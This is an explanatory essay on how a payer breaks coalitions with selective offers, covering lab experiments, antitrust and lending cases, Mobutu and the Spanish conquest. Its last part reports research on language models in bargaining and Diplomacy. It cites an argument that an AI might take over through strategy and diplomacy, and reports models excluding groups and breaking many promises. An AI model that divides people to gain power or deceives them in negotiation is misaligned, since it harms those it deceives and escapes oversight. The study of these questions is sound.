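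A first buyer who signed did much better than the theory predicts, but the second buyer did not. Once the seller had one signature, he offered the other buyer about 5 points on average. In such a round, the first buyer lost about 120 points after counting the payment she received, while the second lost nearly the full 335.

The effect of approaching buyers in turn may depend on the offers they have experienced before. In an earlier experiment, Boone and colleagues started all subjects with uniform offers, and sequential offers then increased exclusion only if the second buyer couldn't see what the first had received. They suggest that buyers' good results in the opening rounds led them to aim for similar results later. The later experiment, in which each subject played only one version, is the better test of sequential offers alone. Boone and colleagues conclude that competition authorities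 should be suspicious of a firm that staggers its exclusive contracts, since a contract with a legitimate purpose doesn't require such timing.

### The ruler's game between strangers

In the experiments on Weingast's game, one subject plays the ruler and two others each play a group of citizens, with the payoffs from the earlier table (a victim loses 6, a beneficiary gains 1 and resisting costs 1). If beneficiaries are selfish, talk between the two citizens should make no difference in a single round.

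Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that rulers were less likely to rob anyone when citizens could communicate. Without communication, rulers left everyone alone 7 per cent of the time. When citizens could tell each other what they intended to do, this rose to between 25 and 37 per cent, depending on whether they communicated before or after the ruler chose. Cason and Mui report that Rigdon and Smith (2010), in *The Role of Solidarity and Reputation Building in Coordinating Collective Resistance*, replicated the finding and added evidence that citizens cared about more than their own earnings.

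The protection depended partly on keeping the messages private. When rulers could read them, citizens sent different messages, and rulers used them to choose whom to rob.

In their later study of repetition, Cason and Mui ran 42 more sessions with 378 new subjects at a university in the United States and another in Australia. The American subjects typically earned between US$25 and US$40. Each subject made decisions over many rounds, and subjects who played the ruler kept that role throughout.

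Some rulers began by robbing both citizens. Nearly half of these attempts came in the first ten rounds, and the citizens jointly resisted 69 per cent of the early ones. After that, rulers shared the proceeds with one citizen in 95.5 per cent of robberies. Weingast's model predicts this pattern when citizens are good at coordinating, and the rulers arrived at it by trial and error.

### Repeated play

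To measure how much repetition helps, Cason and Mui compared four arrangements in which the citizens couldn't talk. In the later rounds, the robbery rate was:

- 92.5 per cent when the subjects met new partners every round;
- 87.9 per cent when groups stayed together for a random number of rounds, eight on average;
- 79.8 per cent when groups stayed together for exactly eight rounds;
- 67.4 per cent when groups stayed together for all fifty rounds.

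Only the last of these is clearly lower than the first. The reduction for eight-round groups is borderline, and the one for groups of random length could easily be due to chance. Even in the best case, rulers robbed someone about two thirds of the time.

When subjects met new partners every round but could send each other a message, the robbery rate was 75.3 per cent, not significantly different from the rate in groups that stayed together for fifty rounds but could not communicate. In groups that stayed together for fifty rounds and could communicate, the rate fell below 45 per cent.

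Repetition helped citizens less than Weingast hoped, partly because rulers could use later rounds to punish resistance. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round groups in which the ruler robbed in at least six rounds. In nine of these groups, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round, and in eight of the nine the ruler robbed her next. When both citizens resisted in the first round, he switched to robbing the beneficiary in ten of thirteen cases. These counts leave out rulers who stopped robbing early, so they overstate how often resistance led to punishment. But across all the repeated games, rulers were also more likely to switch victims after a beneficiary resisted.

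The robbery also usually ended through the beneficiary's resistance. In 30 of the eight-round games, the ruler tried robbery but was leaving both citizens alone by the end, and in 26 of those the beneficiary had resisted him at some point. A beneficiary who resisted risked becoming the victim, but the robbery would probably continue if she didn't.

Groups resisted jointly more often in their first three rounds together than in later ones. According to Cason and Mui, this is partly because rulers stopped robbing in groups where early resistance had worked, so later robberies were mostly in groups that had given up.

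### Hiding who resisted

To test whether fear of punishment was keeping beneficiaries from resisting, Cason and Mui ran a version of the eight-round game in which the computer randomly swapped the two citizens' labels every round. The ruler could see that the last beneficiary had resisted but couldn't tell which citizen she was now. The citizens couldn't send messages in this version.

In the later rounds, beneficiaries resisted 30.2 per cent of the time when the ruler could not identify them, compared with 12.8 per cent when the ruler could. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Since the rest of the game stayed the same, hiding the citizens' identities must have caused most or all of the increase.

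Cason and Mui attribute the increase to the ruler's inability to punish the beneficiary, but swapping the labels also stopped him from rewarding the same citizen round after round. A citizen who took his money this round had an even chance of being the victim in the next, even if he wasn't trying to punish anyone. If the robbery continued, she would lose an average of 2.5 per round (half of the 6 she might lose minus half of the 1 she might gain) instead of gaining 1, so even a selfish beneficiary had a reason to resist. Both effects arise because the ruler can't tell the citizens apart, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

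### What a stated intention does

In the versions with communication, each citizen saw the ruler's choice and could then send the other a message saying either that she intended to resist or that she didn't. The ruler knew that the citizens could communicate but couldn't see the messages.

The beneficiary's message mattered most. If she didn't say she would resist, joint resistance followed at most 4 per cent of the time, even if the victim had said he would. If both said they would resist, they did so together in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on how the experimenters formed the groups. In groups of fixed length, joint resistance reached about 30 per cent even when only the beneficiary had said she would resist.

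The payoffs explain the difference. A victim already has an obvious reason to resist, so the beneficiary learns little from her message, but she needs to know what sort of person the beneficiary is. She loses 6 if she does nothing, 7 if she resists alone and 1 if they resist together, so she should resist if she thinks the beneficiary has a better than one in six chance of joining her. Beneficiaries resisted between about 10 and 30 per cent of the time, so without a message, many victims were guessing close to the break-even point, and a believable promise from the beneficiary was enough to decide the question.

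Communication also reduced wasted resistance. Only one citizen resisted in 28 to 42 per cent of robberies without messages and in 22 to 29 per cent with them. Cason and Mui found that current messages predicted resistance better than the citizens' actions in the previous round did. In groups that stayed together for fifty rounds, the rate of joint resistance in the first round, when citizens had no past behaviour to judge by, was 25 per cent without messages and 80.6 per cent with them.

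Free conversation was more effective than a choice between two messages. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) found that successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when citizens could write what they liked. The improvement came more from the free text than from several chances to state an intention. Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser later studied free-form messages in coordination experiments and proposed that people use them to convey both what they plan to do and how strongly they want the other person to follow their lead.

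Many real coalitions consist of organizations, and appeals to fairness might move a committee less than a single person. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replaced each individual player with a group. Rulers robbed and citizens resisted at the same rates as in the individual game, and communication still helped. This is some evidence that the results apply to groups as well as individuals, though a student group is much simpler than a company or a government.

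### Why some people refuse a profitable bribe

In the basic models, people care only about their own payoffs, so such refusals cannot occur. Cason and Mui suggest that some beneficiaries are altruistic punishers, people who will pay to punish behaviour they consider wrong even if they will never meet the offender again.

The game's payoffs determine how strong this motive has to be. Joining a successful challenge leaves a beneficiary 2 worse off than standing aside. If she is certain that the victim will fight, she resists only if she would rather lose 2 than see the robbery succeed. If she thinks there is an even chance that the victim will fight, she must be willing to lose 3 to prevent it, and at one chance in three, 4. A beneficiary with fairly strong principles may therefore take the money because she doubts that the victim will fight. This is another reason communication can increase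 resistance without making anyone less selfish.

In the exclusive-dealing experiment, 25 to 30 per cent of second buyers refused offers above 335 points after the first buyer had refused, even though they could be certain that signing would pay them more. They probably gave up little money. Accepted second offers in this situation averaged 346 to 350 points, only 11 to 15 more than the buyer would lose by signing, and 15 points were worth about four euro cents. By refusing, the second buyer could restore 335 points to the first buyer and deprive the seller of most of his profit.

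Loyalty to someone who has already held out may be part of the explanation. First buyers, who had nobody to be loyal to yet, accepted every offer above 335 points. But sellers made only about 22 such offers, and those who did may have been unusually generous.

People also refuse offers that fall short of what they hoped to earn. Landeo describes another experiment she ran with Spier, on contracts that charge a buyer a penalty for switching to a new seller. Sellers could in theory have used the penalty to take almost all of the newcomer's profit, but they settled for far more equal divisions. In one version, Landeo and Spier let the seller impose a division that nobody could refuse. They concluded from the comparison that dislike of inequality explained at most a small part of the result, and that the players' earnings targets, which depended partly on ideas of fairness, explained more.

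How a briber can respond to a refusal depends on why the member refused. If she wants a larger share, he can pay her more. Paying her more also helps if she dislikes his gains, because she gives up more money by refusing and he keeps less for her to resent. If she is loyal to the other members, he may have to conceal how the deal affects them. None of these experiments offered enough money to show how many people who refuse on principle would still refuse a large bribe.

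### Small sums, small groups and inexperienced payers

These experiments are good at identifying causes because the experimenter can let some subjects talk and others not, or hide a name, while leaving everything else the same. This is rarely possible with real cartels or governments. Landeo repeats Plott's argument that a theory that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work in a more complicated world. By that standard, the prediction that sequential offers cost nothing looks doubtful, while the prediction that rulers will learn to pay one group and rob another has held up well.

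The rates are harder to generalize beyond the laboratory. Landeo cites Falk and Heckman, who found that larger sums have mixed effects, which seem to depend on the experiment. The largest sums in these studies were a few dozen dollars, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a life-changing offer or a potentially fatal loss.

Group size is a more serious problem. In a coalition of two, each member has only one other person to worry about, can reach that person with a single message, and knows exactly whom defecting would harm. Members of a coalition of thousands have none of these advantages, and the payer can keep looking until he finds some who don't care about the rest. If 30 per cent of people refuse a profitable bribe, that can protect a pair well, because the payer may need the particular person who refuses. It doesn't protect a large coalition that fails when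 half its members defect, because the payer can recruit enough defectors from the other 70 per cent.

The payers were also students with no more experience than the people they were trying to buy. A skilled seller would have made a comfortable offer to the second buyer every time the first one refused. First buyers would then have learned that refusing seldom worked, and their price would probably have fallen. The 250 points that exclusion cost in Copenhagen may therefore be more than an expert would have to pay. However, the experimenter guaranteed that every payer's money would arrive, and real bribers often lack such a guarantee.

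### Where the two sets of experiments disagree about talk

In both sets of experiments, talk helped a coalition whose members would all gain by holding out together. The results differed when the payer favoured one member. In Landeo and Spier's experiment, sellers responded to talk between buyers with divide-and-conquer offers, and kept more of their power than sellers who had to treat both buyers alike. In Cason and Mui's, talk between the citizens reduced robbery even though the ruler was already paying one of them to stand aside.

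Social preferences can't easily account for the difference. A buyer who is offered slightly more than her loss gives up almost nothing by refusing, while a beneficiary who resists gives up her share and also pays the cost of resistance. If concern for others were all that mattered, the buyers should have been harder to divide.

A likelier cause is that Cason and Mui fixed the size of the bribe. Their ruler could choose whom to rob, but he always gave the beneficiary exactly 1, so unlike the sellers, he couldn't respond to talk by paying her more. If he could have given her 2 of the 3 he took, he would still have kept 1, and joining a successful challenge would have cost her 3 instead of 2. The fall in robbery from 92.5 to 75.3 per cent among strangers who could talk would therefore probably have been smaller if the ruler could have raised his offer.

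## Cases from markets and politics

Observers of real markets and states have to guess the payoffs, which an experimenter would set. The theory fits a case only if the coalition failed once enough members had defected and each defection hurt the members who held out. It also matters whether the payer favoured some members over others, whether it paid less than the harm it caused, and how the members responded.

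### Exclusive contracts in the US Supreme Court

In an unpublished version of their reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen and colleagues concede that their theory of naked exclusion does not fit the three Supreme Court cases that did most to shape the law on exclusive contracts. In each case, the contracts covered too little of the market to keep a rival below its minimum efficient scale.

In *Jefferson Parish* (1984), a New Orleans hospital bought all its anaesthesia from one group of doctors, and an anaesthetist outside the group sued. The area had at least 20 hospitals, and about 70 per cent of patients from the relevant part of the city went to the others. In *Standard Stations* (1949), Standard Oil of California required its filling stations to buy only its petrol, but it sold less than a quarter of the petrol in the western states, and more than 75 competitors stayed in business. In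 *Tampa Electric* (1961), a coal company argued that its 20-year supply contract, which covered about 1 per cent of the region's coal, was illegal, in order to escape it.

The Court condemned only the Standard Oil contracts, and the theory gives no reason to condemn those either. A firm with 70 per cent of the market can't shut out a rival that needs only 10 per cent, so a seller's own size isn't enough to determine whether it can exclude rivals.

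Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley (2013), in *Exclusive Dealing*, show how demanding the condition can be with an example of nine producers and 90 shops. Each producer must sell to about seven shops to cover its fixed costs, and at least two independent producers must survive to keep the price down. Those two need 14 shops between them, so the excluder must sign up 77 of the 90, about 86 per cent.

On this basis, Ramseyer and colleagues criticize an appeals court for banning the exclusive contracts of Dentsply, which sold three quarters of the false teeth in America. They side with the trial judge, who thought enough dealers remained free to prevent a monopoly. The appeals court thought the dealers tied to Dentsply were the main route to the laboratories that buy teeth. The courts disagreed about how much access to the market a rival needs, and equally about how to measure that access.

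*Lorain Journal* (1951) looks more like the model. The only daily newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, refused to sell space to businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. A radio station needs a fair number of advertisers, and a small town may have few to spare. However, the newspaper threatened advertisers rather than paying them, and Rasmusen and colleagues raise three objections to applying their theory here. First, advertisers in a small town might easily have coordinated, although there were at least 54 of them. Second, the station was already on the air, so advertisers who gave it up lost something at once and would have wanted compensation. Third, a later study estimated that the station lost only about 15 per cent of its revenue, which may not have been enough to close it.

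### Google's payments for default placement

Scale was central to the US government's case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. It paid $26.3 billion in 2021, with Apple receiving the largest share, and the contracts covered about half of all US searches.

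A search engine improves by recording what people look for and which results they click on, so a rival with few users has a worse product, which makes it harder to attract more. The contracts kept rivals from collecting enough queries to compete and discouraged new firms from entering, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta's later opinion on remedies. Each contract makes the alternatives to Google a little worse, as in Genicot and Ray's model, and there is no sharp threshold.

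A phone maker that signs with Google leaves other phone makers with weaker search engines to choose from, but the signers are not the main victims. Much of the harm falls on advertisers, who pay more, and on users. This most closely matches Wright's theoretical account of shops that share an incumbent's monopoly profit at the expense of shoppers.

The payments were also much larger than the token sums that scattered buyers might accept. Apple controls so many searches that its business alone might have made a rival viable, so it was in a much stronger position than one buyer among a hundred. But Google would have paid something for default placement even with no rival to shut out, because it brings searches and therefore advertising revenue. The size of the payments therefore doesn't prove that Google was buying exclusion.

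Google says that its partners preferred its product. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company claims to have won "fair and square" and says there is no evidence that its partners would otherwise have chosen a rival. Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in its American browser in 2014 and returned to Google three years later, which gives Google's claim some support. But the claim doesn't fully answer the point about scale. If the contracts kept rivals small and their products poor, partners would choose Google for its quality, and the contracts would still be part of the reason.

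Mehta's remedies, issued in September 2025, allowed the payments to continue but changed their terms. Google may not sign exclusive contracts or make payments conditional on partners keeping its products for more than a year. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors. In the model's terms, the one-year limit gives partners regular chances to leave, and data sharing reduces the scale a rival needs, which raises the number of partners Google would have to pay to keep the rival out.

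The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to ban the payments because losing the money would cause Google's partners substantial and in some cases "crippling" harm. After years of payments, some recipients depended on the money so heavily that their dependence became a reason to let the payments continue. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban* objects that the remedies barely address the conduct at the centre of the case. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes Judge Mehta as "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if the other measures don't substantially restore competition.

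The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not yet had to hand over any data because a technical committee was still working out the terms. Google has asked the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling. In July the Justice Department and the states defended the ruling and asked the court to consider a payment ban (Perlman 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). In October the states argued again for a ban, saying that without one Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

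### Serta and the lenders it left out

Corporate loans are a much clearer case because the contract sets the share of votes needed to change its terms. When many lenders share a large loan, those holding more than half of it can usually change most of the terms. A borrower in trouble can therefore offer a bare majority a better deal in return for votes that push the others down the queue for repayment.

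The American mattress maker Serta Simmons did this in June 2020. In 2016 it had borrowed $1.95 billion in first-lien loans, which had first claim on most of its assets, and $450 million in second-lien loans, which came next. When the pandemic closed shops, it needed cash and invited competing proposals from its lenders. The deal it chose worked like this:

1. A group holding a majority of the loans lent Serta $200 million in new money. This new loan went to the front of the queue.
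2. The same lenders swapped about $1.2 billion of their old loans for about $875 million of new ones, which came second. They received 74 cents of new loan for each dollar of first-lien loan and 39 cents for each dollar of second-lien loan.
3. They used their votes to amend the old contract so that it allowed all this.
4. The lenders left out kept their old loans, which now stood behind more than $1 billion of other debt.

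A rough example shows why a lender would give up a dollar of old debt for 74 cents of new. Suppose Serta was worth $1 billion before the new money arrived and owed $1.9 billion on its first-lien loans, including $900 million to lenders who would be left out of the deal. Without the deal, all the first-lien lenders would get about 53 cents on the dollar. With the deal, and assuming the new cash keeps its value, the company is worth $1.2 billion. The first $1.075 billion goes to the lenders who took part, leaving $125 million for the rest.

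| Recovered per dollar of first-lien loan | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders who took part | 53 cents | 74 cents |
| Lenders left out | 53 cents | 14 cents |

In this example, the majority would accept even if all the lenders could talk freely, since 74 cents is better than 53. A lender who expects the deal to go through without her would accept much less, because she would otherwise get only 14 cents. Serta could therefore profit both from outbidding the coalition and from each member's fear that the others will accept.

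Serta won the votes mostly by moving the lenders who agreed ahead of the left-out lenders in the order of repayment. In this respect it resembled Weingast's ruler more than the incumbent seller. The example leaves out any good the deal did. Serta needed money, and the $200 million may have helped it survive a few more years before it filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

Some of the left-out lenders, including the investment firm Apollo, had themselves proposed a rival deal that would have moved collateral out of the other lenders' reach. The two groups were competing to be the majority that Serta paid.

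The loan contract did contain a protection that a majority could not vote away. Serta had to share repayments among the lenders in proportion to what it owed them, unless it bought loans back through an "open market purchase". Serta claimed this exception, and the bankruptcy court agreed. On 31 December 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *In re Serta Simmons Bedding*. It held that an open market purchase takes place on the market where such loans normally trade, but Serta had negotiated privately with lenders it chose.

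The Fifth Circuit also struck out the part of Serta's bankruptcy plan that promised to cover the favoured lenders' losses if the other lenders sued them. The favoured lenders had wanted this protection as part of the deal, and they lost it four and a half years later. On the same day, however, a New York appeals court upheld a similar deal by the telecoms company Mitel, whose contract let it buy back loans without saying that it had to do so on the open market. Whether the excluded lenders were protected depended on a few words in each contract.

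### Pacts between lenders

Lenders have responded with cooperation agreements, contracts in which they promise not to deal with the borrower separately. Dal Bó thought enforceable agreements of this kind could protect a committee from bribery. Mondaq's *Optimum's Shot Across The Bow* explains that cooperation agreements guard against what the industry calls "creditor-on-creditor violence", in which some lenders make a deal with the borrower at the expense of the rest.

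The most prominent example involves the American broadband company Optimum, formerly Altice USA. In July 2024 its lenders signed a pact that requires a two-thirds majority to approve any deal and bars members from negotiating alone. VCCircle's *Apollo, Ares, other firms accused of blocking debt refinancing* reports Optimum's claim that the members hold 99 per cent of its loans and bonds. Such a pact discourages defection and raises the number of lenders the company has to win over. But unless it also guarantees equal terms, the company could still win over two thirds of the group with a deal that hurts the other third.

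Optimum sued the lenders in November 2025, claiming that the pact breaks antitrust law. It calls the ban on separate talks a group boycott and the requirement to bargain with a single committee price-fixing. According to Optimum, the members control about 88 per cent of the relevant credit market, so it can't easily borrow elsewhere. It also says that the pact stops it from buying back its own debt at market prices. That complaint has some merit, because a lender who sells at a discount might hurt nobody, and a ban on all separate dealing stops harmless trades along with harmful ones.

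National Law Review's *The Antitrust Attack on Co-op Agreements Is a Stunt*, which takes the lenders' side, replies that lenders under one loan contract do not compete the way rival drug suppliers do, and that the contract already requires them to act together. It expects courts to examine particular terms, such as penalties for talking to the borrower or limits on selling the debt, but not to outlaw pacts altogether. It also takes the lawsuits as evidence that the pacts work. The lawsuits do suggest that the pacts hurt borrowers, but a borrower would sue just as readily whether a pact blocked good deals or bad ones.

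In another case, lenders left out of a pact are suing its members. Bondholders with a majority of the debt of Selecta, a Swiss vending-machine company, agreed to negotiate as a group, and in June 2025 they reached a restructuring that let some of them take control of the business. Bloomberg's *Selecta, Majority Lenders Ask Judge to Toss Antitrust Suit* reports that the deal was formally proportional, but that creditors outside the pact risked a larger loss if they swapped into the most senior new debt. The majority answers that the bond contracts gave it the right to decide, that creditors knew this when they bought, and that coordination prevents costlier bankruptcies. A pact can stop a borrower from dividing its lenders if nearly all of them join, but if only a majority joins, the members can use it to do to the minority what Serta's chosen lenders did to the others.

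A pact among creditors binds only those who join it, even if nearly all of them do. In the month it sued, Optimum borrowed $2 billion from JPMorgan, secured on assets it had moved out of its existing creditors' reach, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Backs Altice USA’s Refinancing of TPG, Goldman Debt* (2026). The bank's asset-management arm was one of the firms Optimum was suing. In June 2026 Optimum moved its eastern business into a subsidiary that was also out of the lenders' reach. The lenders sued in September, alleging that the company was shifting value to its owner, Patrick Drahi, and other insiders, and had threatened to ruin the business unless they accepted new loans worth billions less. Optimum denies this. It owed about $21 billion at the time, according to Neenan's *Creditors Sue Optimum, Allege Fraudulent Schemes to Address Billions in Debt* (2026).

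The lenders now seem likely to get much of what they wanted. On 23 November 2026 Optimum asked the court to pause its antitrust case for 30 days so the two sides could discuss a settlement (Geoghegan 2026, *Optimum Eyes Deal In Apollo, BlackRock Debt Antitrust Suit*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the company is close to a deal that would give its lenders control and end the litigation (cited in Hearn, *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation*). A settlement would leave the legality of the pact undecided.

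Antitrust law can stop a dominant firm from dividing its customers, but courts are also suspicious of agreements among firms to act together. Lenders who unite against a borrower may therefore have to defend their agreement in court, while only the loan contract limits the borrower's separate offers to them.

### Mobutu's Zaire

Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Congo, which he renamed Zaire, from 1965 to 1997 while the country grew poorer. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier use him as their example of a ruler who stays in power because he can offer bribes, even though he never has to pay them.

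*The Rise and Decline of the Zairian State* (Crawford Young and Thomas Turner, 1985) describes President Mobutu as a ruler who paid his supporters constantly. Officials depended on his favour and could lose their posts at any time. In 1973 he seized thousands of shops, farms and other businesses from foreigners and gave many of them to politicians and their associates. This is close to Weingast's case of a ruler who robs one group to benefit another. It was also wasteful, since many of the new owners stripped the businesses and supplies collapsed.

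The career of Nguza Karl-i-Bond shows how Mobutu treated individual opponents. Nguza was foreign minister until 1977, when a court sentenced him to death for treason. Mobutu pardoned him and later made him prime minister. Nguza then fled abroad, denounced Mobutu before a committee of the US Congress, came home, and became ambassador to Washington. In 1991, when Nguza was a leader of the Sacred Union, an alliance of opposition parties, Mobutu offered to make him prime minister again. He accepted, and the opposition lost one of its main figures just as it was trying to force a transition to democracy.

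Nguza's appointment was clearly selective, and it hurt the allies he left behind. Whether there was a threshold is less clear. The Sacred Union survived his departure, expelled him and kept pressing Mobutu. In 1992 a national conference elected the Union's best-known leader, Étienne Tshisekedi, as prime minister, but Mobutu kept control of the best army units and the central bank and never let him govern properly. Buying Nguza may have weakened the opposition but not caused its failure.

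Foreign support is a competing explanation for Mobutu's survival in power, and Georges Nzongola-Ntalaja gives it much more weight in *The Congo from Leopold to Kabila* (2002). When rebels invaded the mining province of Shaba in 1977, Moroccan troops helped Mobutu drive them out. French and Belgian paratroopers did the same a year later. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier include foreign aid in their account, but as money for bribes, whereas foreign soldiers protected Mobutu whether or not he could divide his opponents.

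Mobutu's fall fits the theory loosely. Western governments cut their aid after the Cold War, he printed money to pay his troops, and the troops rioted when traders refused the new banknotes. But he lasted several more years, until a rebellion backed by Rwanda and Uganda removed him. His opponents at home had still not managed to unite.

### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later, he and a much larger number of local allies captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, argues that small groups have sometimes conquered large societies with only a moderate lead in technology, helped by skill in strategy and diplomacy, and that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead either. Disease killed huge numbers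 of people in Mexico and Peru, so he also includes Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without the help of an epidemic.

Historians support the part about allies more than the part about Spanish cunning. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that native allies did most of the fighting and had aims of their own. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege, alongside tens of thousands of local warriors. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards before joining them. It had no coalition with the Mexica to betray, so Cortés was taking advantage of an existing division.

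A coalition against the Spaniards did become possible in 1520. The Mexica drove them out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could have destroyed them. Mexica envoys came to propose peace and a common front. Some Tlaxcalan leaders, notably the general Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but those who distrusted the Mexica prevailed, largely because Tlaxcala had no reason to believe an old enemy's offer. Tlaxcala was as close to pivotal as any party in these cases, and the Mexica proposal was the kind of counter-offer that members left out of a bargain might make.

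According to Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, the promises Cortés made to the Tlaxcalans in return included permanent freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils, control of neighbouring towns such as Cholula, and command of a fortress in Tenochtitlan. The exact terms are uncertain because the evidence comes mainly from Tlaxcalans who testified decades later, when they were claiming privileges.

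What Tlaxcala received is better documented. Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952) describes a province that governed itself through a council, had a coat of arms, and answered directly to the Spanish Crown instead of to a private Spanish lord. It did not get the towns or the fortress, and it had to pay a yearly tribute in maize. Its people also died in great numbers from the new diseases. Tlaxcala's bargaining power had been greatest when the Spaniards were desperate, and by the time it tried to collect, they needed it less.

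Smaller allies did worse. In 1560 the council of Huejotzingo, another city that had helped Cortés, wrote to the king of Spain. The council reminded him that the city had supplied food and men against the Mexica, and complained that the tribute now demanded was ruining it.

In the models, each member knows x*, her loss if the coalition fails, but in 1520 the Tlaxcalans had no experience of Spanish rule and could not have foreseen a colony that would last three centuries. They did know what the Mexica had done to them, and they may have made a sensible bargain given what they knew, even if in hindsight they seem to have accepted too little for their independence. Some of what followed, especially the epidemics, would probably have happened whichever side they took. Smallpox also weakened Tenochtitlan before the siege and killed its new ruler, so it is hard to tell how much the alliance contributed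 to the victory.

### Refused offers and mixed motives

These cases can't show how often divide-and-rule offers succeed, and counting famous cases would exaggerate the success rate because failed offers are less likely to be recorded. A loan deal that rearranges a billion dollars of debt ends up in court, but a borrower who approaches a few lenders and is turned down may leave no public record. Historians remember Nguza because he kept accepting offers.

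The record probably misses some of the most successful offers too. If scattered buyers sign for almost nothing because each expects the others to, nobody notices a large payment, and no single victim loses enough to pay for a lawsuit. Court cases come disproportionately from disputes between rich parties, such as Apollo and Serta, who can afford lawyers and know what they have lost. The evidence is thinnest for large groups of small members, where the theory predicts offers are cheapest.

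The purpose of a payment is also hard to establish. Ramseyer and colleagues list several ordinary reasons for exclusive contracts. A producer may want to protect trade secrets, stop a shop from using the producer's advertising to sell a rival's goods, or stop a filling station from selling inferior petrol under the producer's brand. A government post can reward an ally, bring in a competent minister, split the opposition, or do all three. Even if the payer admitted hoping to divide the group, that wouldn't prove that the group would otherwise have held together.

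Loan contracts offer the best chance of separating these explanations, because many companies borrow on similar terms but protect minority lenders differently. If borrowers made selective offers mainly where a majority of lenders could impose losses on the rest, and stopped once lenders changed the contracts to prevent this, the borrowers' need for cash alone would not explain the pattern. No such comparison is available for Mobutu or Cortés, who could both use soldiers as well as gifts.

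## What AI systems have done in coalition games and towards people

Researchers who study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can replay the same negotiation dozens of times and read every message, while a historian can only guess why Nguza kept accepting Mobutu's offers. Their work bears on three questions: whether models can design a good selective offer, whether they make such offers without being told to, and whether people accept them. Most of the evidence is about the first and comes from games in which models play one another.

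### Choosing whom to leave out

To break a coalition cheaply, the dominant party has to work out how many members it needs and pay only those. Ali (2026) tested something close to this in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. One model played three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a fixed menu and put it to a vote. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

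OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, with two final offers per game under each voting rule. When an offer needed votes from only two of the three representatives, 15 of 24 passed, and all 15 left one group worse off. When all three had to agree, only 2 of 24 passed, and both helped everyone.

The results under majority rule look like skilful exclusion, but Ali's later games suggest a simpler explanation. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 games in which all three votes were necessary. The payoffs in one of them were:

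| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the second group asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The offered plan would have passed if it had needed only two votes, since it would have given the third group 29 more than the fallback. But the second group would have lost 9, so its representative voted no. The proposer's group got 41 when it could probably have had 57.

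Despite a reminder that it needed three votes, Qwen made offers that harmed the second group in 54 of the 60 games. All of these offers failed. When the display also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of harmful offers fell to 29. Qwen seems to have chosen its own highest payoff without checking who had to agree. A proposer that does this under majority rule can exclude someone by accident.

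Ali also replayed GPT-4.1's games with a hint, which included a count of the groups that would gain, a reminder of the number of votes needed and an instruction to expect voters to oppose a loss. The hint raised by about 32 percentage points how often GPT-4.1 chose the most profitable plan that could pass. A few lines of code can supply such a count, so this weakness is unlikely to protect a coalition for long. Finding the right people to pay would be harder without a menu that lists everyone's payoffs.

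### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate, often in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. The rules don't bind them to their promises. Meta's CICERO played at a human level in 2022, but it needed training on human games and a separate planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets general-purpose models play without special training.

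Researchers tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35 per cent, and Kimi K2 broke the largest, 51 per cent. The models mostly kept promises to stay out of another player's way, but broke 66 to 76 per cent of promises to support another player's units.

Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a breach, and they note that models often write support orders that the game rejects. They also used another model to judge which promises were kept, and repeated judgments agreed only moderately well. The figures show that a model's promise is unreliable, but not how often the model meant to deceive.

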